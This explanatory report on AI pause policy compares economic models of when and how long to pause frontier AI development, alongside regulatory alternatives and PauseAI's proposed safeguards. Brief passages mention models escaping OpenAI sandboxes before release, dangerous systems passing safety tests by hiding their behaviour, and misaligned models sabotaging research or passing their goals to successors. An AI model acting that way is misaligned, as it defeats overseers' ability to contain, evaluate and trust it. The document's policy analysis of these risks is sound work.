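The danger could also be one that safety research can't reduce, such as an engineered pandemic. That danger stays constant while the gains from research shrink. If it is 0.1 percent a year, the best pause in Gan's scenario lasts about 7 years, and if it is 1 percent a year, just under 5. These lengths depend heavily on the safety yield. At a fifth of Gan's yield, with the full-speed risk still at 75 percent, the best pause would be about 27 years for a 0.1 percent annual danger and 16 for a 1 percent one.

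Less productive research calls for a longer pause because it takes longer to finish, as long as it is still worth waiting for. If a month of research removes less than about 0.17 percent of later hazard, even the first month of pause does more harm than good.

### Reasons to start later

A later pause could be better than an early one for two reasons. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, because researchers can study the failures that matter and use the models as assistants. Findings from weak systems may also become less useful as systems change, so later findings have less time to become outdated. But a developer that postpones its pause goes through the intervening levels of capability without the extra protection, and then has a more dangerous system during the pause.

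Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the freed research compute goes to safety. Afterwards, development follows its old path exactly a year late. He varies how much the safety yield rises over the takeoff period and how much of the knowledge gained at the beginning is still useful at the end.

| Safety yield at the end of the takeoff | Knowledge that lasts | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
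|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting is clearly worthwhile only if yield rises and knowledge fades. Even then the gain is modest, since the risk is 27 percent if the pause starts at month 9.2 and 30 percent if it starts at once. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start in the last row is month 26.1, and waiting until then lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points, twice as much as before.

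A regulator who doesn't know which row is true also has to consider how much harm a wrong guess would do. If the first row is true and the regulator waits until month 9.2, risk falls by 51 points in Gan's equations instead of 60, a loss of about 9 points. Pausing too early when the last row is true loses about 3 points. If these were the only two possibilities, waiting would be the better choice only if the regulator were at least about 74 percent sure that the last row was true.

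Waiting too long is even worse. In the first row, starting the same pause at month 17 would raise the probability of catastrophe to 81 percent. During a real takeoff, nobody will know whether it is month 15 or month 17, because the end date only becomes clear afterwards.

### Counting the people alive today

These calculations leave out ordinary deaths, but Bostrom bases his case on the possibility that superintelligence could prevent most of them. He asks which launch date would give people alive today the best expected outcome, counting both the length and quality of their lives and setting aside future generations. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

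His opening model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it still lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

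which holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Most people who worry about AI risk don't want to give up superintelligence forever, so the next model lets the launch wait while safety research lowers the risk. Write m₀ for today's death rate (1 in 40 a year), m₁ for the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r for the rate at which the risk declines. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

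(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This is almost exactly Binder's condition, except that it uses ordinary mortality of 2.5 percent a year instead of the about 0.1 percent from other catastrophes. The table gives delays calculated from Bostrom's formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk is now 20% | Delay if it is now 50% | Delay if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its value | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
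| 10% of its value | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% of its value | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% of its value | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Launching can also be the best choice in the model at levels of risk that most people would find shocking. For example, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent of its value a year.

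Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. If people care less about the distant future, the extra centuries count for less, so the best delay gets longer. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it rises from the 9.4 years in the table to 11.3. If life after the launch is also better, the best delay gets shorter, though doubling the quality of life has most of the effect of a thousandfold improvement. If people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, they should be more cautious.

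The best date also differs from person to person. Under the formula, the 9.4-year delay shrinks to four months for someone with ten years left to live and grows to almost 13 years for someone with sixty. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off shortens the best delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Fast to the harbour, slow to the berth

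Bostrom's best-known advice comes from a model in which the pace of safety research changes once AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities) is ready to deploy. Before then, progress is moderate because researchers have to work with weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can probe it, adjust it and use it for safety research. He expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

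To see why this favours a short pause, suppose the risk is 20 percent when AGI is ready, falls by 70 percent of its value in the next year, and then falls by only 5 percent of its value a year. While progress is fast, the simple formula gives about 2 percent as the highest risk at which to launch, so waiting is better. After a year, the risk is 6 percent and progress slows. The slower rate raises the limit to 32 percent, so the pause should end at once.

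Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In most of his scenarios, the best length for that pause is from a few months to a few years. In some, it is also better to speed up the earlier phase so that researchers reach the productive period sooner.

That seems to contradict Gan's base case, in which the best time to pause is at the beginning and a pause near the end is harmful. Much of the difference comes from whether a finished but unreleased system is dangerous. In Bostrom's models, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a developer can hold a very capable system for a year at no risk from the system itself. In Gan's model, pausing with such a system is extremely dangerous.

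In the table of monthly savings, standing still at month 17 adds 0.183 to the risk each month, and research removes 0.057. For a pause to reduce risk overall, keeping the system unreleased would have to remove about 69 percent of the risk from standing still. If research were three times as productive by then, removing 7 percent would be enough. The case for a late pause therefore depends on whether developers can contain a dangerous system while they study it. The 2026 escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes happened before release, which is a reason to doubt that they can.

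One reason to keep a late pause short, according to Bostrom, is that AI close to AGI might set off a war or spread the ability to make biological weapons, while new medicines would need years of clinical trials before they lowered death rates. If the death rate doubled once AGI was ready, the best pauses would be somewhat shorter. If an anti-ageing treatment arrived without AGI, people could wait much longer. In his example, a treatment cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, after which a delay of 50 years might be sensible.

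### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects most of all that Bostrom's new paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the vast number of people who could live in the future matters enormously. Human extinction would prevent all of those lives, but in the new paper Bostrom counts it only as the early deaths of about eight billion people who would have died anyway.

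The choice of what to count matters more than any of the refinements. If AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 9.4 years. Binder's rule, which counts only the survival of the species, gives 38 years for the same AI risk if other threats add a risk of 0.1 percent a year.

Giving future people even a little weight makes the best pause much longer. One reader of the paper suggested a case in which people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the 50 percent example, they could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6.3 percent instead of 18.6 percent. The delay can be this much longer because, near its peak, life expectancy changes little with the launch date.

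The model also treats a chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that many people die. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each would count as an improvement in his opening model, because the average lifespan would rise slightly. Few people who accept some risk for everyone would accept that trade. Other readers pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome, and that he treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case instead of estimating how likely it is.

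Häggström also argues that the calculation ignores what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of extinction in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He opposes overriding that answer on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests, which he considers paternalistic. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

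Bostrom writes in the paper that he examines one perspective, that he leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Replying to readers online, he added that he wouldn't defend the perspective as correct or adopt it after weighing everything. He sees it as one part of a more complicated moral view, worth working out separately. He also argued that governments already care far more about living citizens than about people who might exist in a thousand years, and noted that several of his older papers examined the opposite perspective.

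He answered the objection that people want their children to have good lives by saying that many also want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier launch. That answer works only for relatives who are already alive. Häggström anticipated the general defence and finds it too convenient. He thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, because policymakers may act on it before the other half exists.

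A calculation that counts only existing people is useful to anyone who gives those people special weight, as nearly every government does. But the delays it produces are the shortest that someone could reasonably defend on these inputs. Any concern for later generations, or unwillingness to risk other people's lives, makes them longer.

### Weighing economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should use advanced AI before switching it off, rather than how long they should wait before using it. In his main example, AI makes living standards grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. People should stop using it once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. He estimates that a year of life is now worth about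 six times a year's consumption.

How long people should use the AI depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should use it for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. With the higher γ, people who are already comfortable gain little from further growth, so they have less reason to accept the risk. If AI also lowers death rates, Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks, for the same reason as in Bostrom's model.

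Jones's stopping rule also produces a rebound. If a pause halved the annual risk from AI to 0.5 percent, then with γ at 1, people would use AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise from 33 to 50 percent. With γ at 2, it would rise from about 4.4 to 5.3 percent. People would be better off by their own standards, because they would accept the extra risk in exchange for much more growth. But for someone who cares only about preventing extinction, the pause would be a failure unless it came with a limit on how long people used the AI afterwards.

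In a 2024 post on the EA Forum, Houlden extends the model to calculate how long people should pause before going ahead with AI. The extended model includes economic growth that doesn't depend on AI, and safety progress that comes from pausing or from investment. With growth that doesn't depend on AI, living standards keep rising during the pause, so people give up less by waiting. This growth also makes people more cautious, because they have more to lose as they get richer. Houlden corrected the post in August 2025, so pause lengths quoted from the original version may be out of date.

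### Fixed dates and evidence

A government could set the dates of a pause in advance or tie them to evidence. Fixed dates are easy to announce and check, but they stay the same however dangerous AI turns out to be. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent and falls by a tenth each year. According to Bostrom's formula, someone who can't tell which is true should wait 9.4 years. If they could find out, they would wait eight months in the safer case and almost 14 years in the more dangerous one. The average wait would be 7.3 years, two years less, with the same average risk at launch.

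Real tests are less informative. In Bostrom's model of testing, the risk when AGI is ready could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. Leaving aside the improvement between tests, the first test changes the average risk from 50 percent to about 20 percent if the system passes, or about 80 percent if it fails. But such tests can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, because systems with either risk usually pass.

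Under the best policy in this model, developers launch within a year or two if the system repeatedly passes its tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch, compared with having no tests. Bostrom adds that the benefit depends on whether the people in charge let the results change their decision.

It also depends on whether dangerous systems can cheat on the test. If the three riskiest kinds in his list always passed by hiding their behaviour, the average risk after a pass would be 51 percent, but an overseer who trusted the test would believe it was 20 percent. A pause that ends when a system passes is therefore only as reliable as the test, and a weak test could end it sooner than a fixed date would have.

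Waiting for evidence before pausing has a different weakness, which is delay. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development reaches the hazard limit of 0.0492 a month at month 13.1. Suppose development pauses for 12 months, the freed compute goes to safety research, and development then resumes on its old path. Gan's equations give a 36 percent probability of catastrophe if the pause begins the day the limit is reached, and 64 percent if officials need three months to confirm the reading and order the pause. The probability is 15 percent if the same pause begins at the very start of the takeoff.

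A regulator could also set a limit on hazard and let the length of the delay adjust. Gan's hazard limit requires a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A pause of fixed length ends on the same date in all three cases, but the remaining risk varies. A regulator can therefore promise both an end date and a level of risk only if safety research is productive enough.

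Gan estimates how productive safety research has to be. Without any safety knowledge, the final system in his scenario would have a state hazard about 57 times the limit. At his assumed yield, reducing the hazard to the limit would take at least 17.2 months, even with every chip on safety research. The takeoff can last at most 30 months if the delay is limited to a year. If the true yield is below 57 percent of his figure, no rule can meet both the hazard limit and the one-year limit on delay. At 69 percent or more, a developer can meet both by spending a year entirely on safety and then following its old path with all spare compute on safety, which leaves a risk of 8 percent or less.

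A hazard limit can increase total risk. If research yields a quarter of what is assumed and the full-speed risk is held at 75 percent, the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because a low hazard that lasts for years can add up to more risk than a brief high one. Under the same conditions, a 12-month pause near the start, with the freed compute spent on safety, lowers the probability by about 20 points. The limit compares better if weak research also makes full-speed development more dangerous. At half the assumed yield, full speed would then carry a 93.5 percent risk, and the limit would lower it to 88.1 percent, but only with a delay of almost 33 months.

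Other economists are more favourable to rules that respond to evidence. Gan reports that Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), find that a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee. They study uncertainty about how dangerous a technology is, whereas Gan studies uncertainty about how well safety research works. Adapting is more attractive in their setting because evidence of safety lets development speed up.

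People may also fail to follow a rule that depends on judgement. Bostrom compares a government facing a launch date to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Each new set of officials could find reasons to wait a little longer, even if they all thought AI should arrive eventually. He expects competition to prevent these repeated delays in most cases, but not if a single country or an international body controls the decision.

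These results suggest different rules for starting and ending a pause. Starting at a milestone chosen in advance looks safer than waiting for a measured level of danger, because a pause that starts somewhat early loses little of its value, while one that starts a few months late can lose most of it. Evidence is more useful for deciding when to end the pause, since a fixed length will probably be wrong if nobody knows beforehand how fast safety research will go. But the pause also needs a deadline for ending, based on how long rivals can be held off, and a plan made in advance for what to do if the evidence is still bad by then.

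## How can a proposed pause be compared with other measures?

A pause that delays AI by a year can be safer than full-speed development. But governments could achieve the same delay in other ways, and some of those may leave less risk.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four options to the US government. The first is a pause in which all compute serves customers. The second would set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which Gan calls compute floors. The third would require companies to do their AI research with older models. The fourth would cap the monthly risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors. The group would introduce the options roughly in this order, but would not combine compute floors with the older-models rule.

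### What each rule fixes

Compute floors seem to require regulators to tell safety research from capability research, which the AI Futures Project thinks would be very difficult. It proposes instead that companies publish the code and results of nearly everything they run on their safety compute. A company could still use that compute for capability research, but it would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Too much openness could make the safety work less relevant, because companies would avoid using their secret methods in it. The group therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies effectively spent it all on capability.

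A nine-month lag on the models used for AI research would delay the point when a misaligned model is capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. The public would also probably get new models before companies used them for AI research. The lag slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because models improve more in nine months when progress is fast.

Under a risk ceiling, assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company was about to create, and the government would average their estimates. The group's example limit is a 1 percent existential risk per company per month. For comparison, it cites a US aviation limit on the chance of a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

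In August, the group thought a well-run ceiling would be the best of the four. But it warned that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. In December, Lifland wrote that the group preferred capping research compute over blocking models that lack matching safety improvements.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain | What auditors must check |
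|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | How long development stops | Total risk | That nobody trains or improves frontier models |
| Compute floors | Shares of compute | Total risk | How companies use compute and what they publish |
| Older models for research | Age of the research models | Total risk | Which models do AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Monthly hazard | Length of the delay | The hazard itself |

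In Gan's model, if safety research disappoints, risk rises under a pause, compute floors or the older-models rule, while a ceiling leads to more delay. Gan compares this to a classic problem in economics, the choice between fixing a price and fixing a quantity. In pollution policy, for example, a tax fixes the price of each tonne of emissions and lets the total vary, while a cap does the reverse.

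### What a year of delay buys

To compare the rules fairly, Gan adjusts each one so that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. He does this for ten versions of the safety technology, always with a single developer and a 75 percent risk at full speed. He also tests a measure that moves compute from customers to safety research without slowing development. The table gives the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. Each pause starts at its best date.

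| Safety technology | Compute floors | Pause, freed compute to safety | Pause, all compute to customers | Risk ceiling | Older models | More safety research, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | −58.6 | −54.8 | −12.3 | −10.5 | −6.8 | −29.1 |
| A quarter of the yield | −15.3 | −20.8 | −6.4 | +24.5 | +12.1 | −7.4 |
| Half the yield | −34.7 | −35.0 | −8.2 | +20.8 | +6.4 | −14.9 |
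| 1.5 times the yield | −68.1 | −65.5 | −16.7 | −60.1 | −20.3 | −41.0 |
| Yield triples during the takeoff | −63.2 | −55.3 | −13.4 | −65.0 | −18.9 | −35.9 |
| Half of early knowledge fades | −47.2 | −41.9 | −9.5 | +1.9 | +0.1 | −21.3 |
| Learning grows with total safety compute | −70.9 | −67.8 | −16.6 | −73.7 | −36.0 | −43.7 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | −58.6 | −48.7 | −12.3 | +23.9 | −6.8 | −27.7 |
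| A quarter of the danger comes after the takeoff | −60.3 | −54.3 | −11.2 | −19.8 | −12.4 | −30.2 |
| State hazard continues after the takeoff | −64.3 | −55.5 | −11.8 | −52.3 | −29.8 | −32.9 |

A pause with safety research lowers risk in all ten versions, by 21 to 68 points. Compute floors also lower risk in all ten. The ceiling has the widest range of effects, from a 24-point rise in risk to a 74-point fall.

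Much of the difference comes from how much safety research each rule produces. In the main scenario, by the end of the takeoff, compute floors produce as much knowledge as 49 months of ordinary safety research. The pause with safety research produces about 38 months' worth, and the customers-only pause produces about 20, only slightly more than the 18 at full speed.

The older-models rule produces 30 months' worth but lowers risk by only 7 points, because most of its delay comes when AI is already dangerous. A ceiling's delay also comes late. Late delay is much more useful if research becomes more productive as models improve or as compute grows, or if danger continues after the takeoff, and in those cases the ceiling sometimes beats every other rule.

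The last column is useful for judging any pause. In all ten versions, moving compute from customers to safety research without pausing development lowers risk more than a year-long pause in which all compute serves customers.

These results assume that companies comply, and they don't account for rivals. They also depend on Gan's judgement of how much safety knowledge extra compute produces. If researchers' time limits safety work more than compute does, compute floors have a smaller advantage.

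### Promising both a risk limit and a date

A government might want to promise that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that AI will arrive at most a year late. In Gan's scenario, no rule can meet both limits if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes. He shows one rule that meets both if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes.

The lower figure comes from the final system's state hazard. Without safety knowledge, this hazard would be about 57 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, so safety knowledge, S, has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If every chip is used for safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month at Gan's fitted productivity, which he derived from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 17.2 months, or 0.57 of the 30 months the deadline allows.

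Even at 0.57, the developer would have to use every chip for safety work for all 30 months, leaving none to develop the final system. Under the rule that works from 0.69, the developer spends a year entirely on safety research. It then follows its old path, using one eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety.

The final system also has a step hazard as large as its state hazard, so the required S rises by ln 2, to 4.74. At the fitted productivity, Gan's rule produces an S of 6.84 by the end, and 69 percent of that is just enough. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value, Gan's results don't show whether any rule would work.

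Under this rule, customers get no AI services for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The figure is that low only because he expects services to be far more valuable in the later years. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss is 43 percent.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce the loss from the promise. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the developer could spend 7.5 months on safety research before development and serve customers after that, with a five-year loss of 4.1 percent. But if half of the knowledge gained early faded during the takeoff, even the version that puts all spare compute into safety would require productivity 1.07 times the fitted value.

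Total risk can also be high even if the hazard never exceeds a monthly ceiling. Staying at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a cumulative hazard of 1.476, which means a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Under Gan's rule, the chance is 8 percent or less because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. To guarantee a low total risk, a government would need to limit the cumulative hazard instead, and it would still need enough safety research before the deadline.

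### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. People learn about the technology "by doing", as developers scale it up, and "by waiting", as time passes. Scaling up is irreversible. Developers may know more than the regulator, and they are more willing to take risks because they bear less of the harm or capture more of the gain.

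Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses what it has learned to work out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go further. The company may go slower. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case result across everything the company might know or want.

If a company goes up to the limit, the regulator gets what it would have chosen. If a company that likes to gamble stays below the limit, it's probably keeping the option to stop if it gets bad news, and that caution also benefits the regulator.

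They also prove that, with finitely many levels of technology, this is the only rule that both has that guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. That matters for a pause because companies that expect a government to give in will prepare for the restart instead of the pause. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), has a related result for hard caps that tighten or loosen as the regulator's beliefs change.

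A pause is a speed limit of zero, and these results favour pauses that can end early or continue as evidence arrives. But they don't show what limit a regulator should set. The model includes neither a rival country nor any extra danger from a sudden jump in capability itself, which are two of the main reasons to expect a rebound.

### Five steps for appraising a pause

1. Name the path without the pause. This could be full-speed development, but it could also be another rule with the same delay, or preparation now and a pause later.
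2. Choose a period that includes the restart. A 12-month pause will usually look good if the assessment ends in month 12.
3. Estimate each route to later risk: the wait itself, the accumulated compute, what researchers learn, what rivals do, and the effect on later policy. Cumulative hazards are convenient here because they add up.
4. Find the break-even values. Nobody can measure the safety yield or the danger of rushing, but people can often judge whether a value is above or below some threshold.
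5. Test the worst plausible case, both for the pause and for the alternatives.

### A 12-month pause, step by step

The table applies Gan's equations to two versions of a 12-month pause. In the first, which is the AI Futures Project's pause with a fixed length, all US frontier companies would stop improving their models when they reach the Automated Coder and use all their compute to serve customers. In the second, the freed research compute would go to safety. The comparison assumes that the path without a pause is a full-speed takeoff with a 75 percent risk, and it assesses risk to the end of the takeoff.

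| After the pause | Risk if all compute serves customers | Risk if freed compute goes to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Development resumes at its old pace | 57% | 15% |
| Development resumes with its old share of compute | 70% | 20% |
| The same, and rushing makes steps more dangerous (ζ = 2) | 78% | 24% |
| The same, and half of what researchers learned in the pause transfers | 86% | 56% |

How companies restart after a pause affects the risk much more than the pause itself. If they return to their old research share, the rest of the takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18. This shortens the exposure to dangerous systems but also gives researchers 6.8 fewer months for safety work. In the customers-only version, it raises the risk from 57 to 70 percent.

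That lost research time also changes how much later hazard the research done during the pause must remove for the pause to break even. If development resumes at the old pace, the research has to remove only about 2 percent. If the restart is unrestricted, it has to remove 32 percent, or 45 percent if ζ is 2. Leaving out safety research after the restart would lower the 45 percent figure to about 8 percent. In Gan's scenario, a year-long customers-only pause removes 40 percent, which is between 32 and 45 percent, so whether the pause helps depends on how dangerous rushing is.

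The table leaves out rivals and later policy, but it shows how much added risk from them would cancel the pause's benefit. With an unrestricted restart and ζ at 1, the customers-only pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.167. A separate 15 percent chance of catastrophe would cancel that reduction, for instance from a Chinese project that caught up during the pause. If companies restarted at the old pace, the separate chance would have to be 42 percent to cancel the benefit. The pause could also make a later pause less likely. If that later pause would have removed 0.8 of hazard, making it 21 percentage points less likely would cancel the 0.167 reduction.

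In the worst case in the table, the customers-only pause raises the risk from 75 to 86 percent, but the safety version still lowers it to 56 percent. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, the customers-only pause would still lower it in the best case, to 16 percent, and raise it in the worst, to 33 percent.

The customers-only pause looks even weaker when compared with the alternatives. In Gan's main scenario, compute floors with the same maximum delay leave a 16 percent risk, and moving customers' compute to safety research without any delay leaves 46 percent. However, a government could start the pause quickly and check it easily. On these numbers, the pause makes sense as a temporary measure until compute floors are in place, as the AI Futures Project intends, but not as a year-long policy followed by an unrestricted restart.

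### Release conditions and other safeguards

PauseAI campaigns for an international pause, and its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* lists ways a pause could backfire and remedies for them. To keep a pause from ending too early, the group proposes that it have no fixed length. Development would resume once there was broad technical and democratic agreement that people knew how to build frontier AI safely.

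To avoid a permanent ban, PauseAI would state clearly in advance the conditions for lifting the pause, and would restrict only the largest general models. It would limit overhang by also pausing relevant improvements in hardware and, as far as possible, in algorithms. Regulators could approve some training runs so that safety researchers still had new systems to study. A treaty would bind rival countries, backed by tracking of chip sales and sanctions on violators. The group accepts that military force might be necessary in extreme cases, which would bring serious dangers.

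The release condition is the weakest of these safeguards. PauseAI would wait until "building provably safe AI becomes possible", which may never happen. Such a strict condition protects against an early restart but makes a pause of several decades more likely. One of PauseAI's thresholds would also cover any model expected to be more capable than GPT-4, so it would now stop companies from replacing many of their current products.

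A more useful release condition would describe evidence that researchers could obtain during the pause. For example, a government could require that safety methods developed on older models keep most of their effect on newer ones, and that repeated attempts to break the companies' containment fail. It could also require companies to accept limits on research compute before they restart, so that they don't immediately use all the chips they have accumulated. These tests wouldn't prove that later systems were safe, but people could at least agree on whether a company had passed them.

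The rules also have to cover what happens if the assessors haven't finished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out this problem in a proposed framework for frontier AI. The framework's central requirement is that CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, evaluate models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. Making companies wait until the assessors finish would prevent releases without a completed evaluation, but an understaffed agency could then extend a pause indefinitely. Hiring assessors before the pause starts reduces both risks.

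PauseAI expects politicians to weaken its proposal, and concedes that a compromise might be worse than no pause. For example, a national pause or a badly enforced treaty could let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. PauseAI hopes to prevent such a compromise by being clear and consistent about what it wants. But an appraisal should assess the version a legislature is likely to pass as well as the one supporters recommend.

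Some preparation is useful whether or not a government ever pauses AI. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend policies that would have few drawbacks if the risks turned out to be overblown. The AI Futures Project suggests trying a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now, partly to learn which results companies should publish. Its members disagree about whether aggressive slowing would already be a good idea, but they all support a moderate trial. If compute floors were ready before the Automated Coder arrived, a government might not need the customers-only pause at all.
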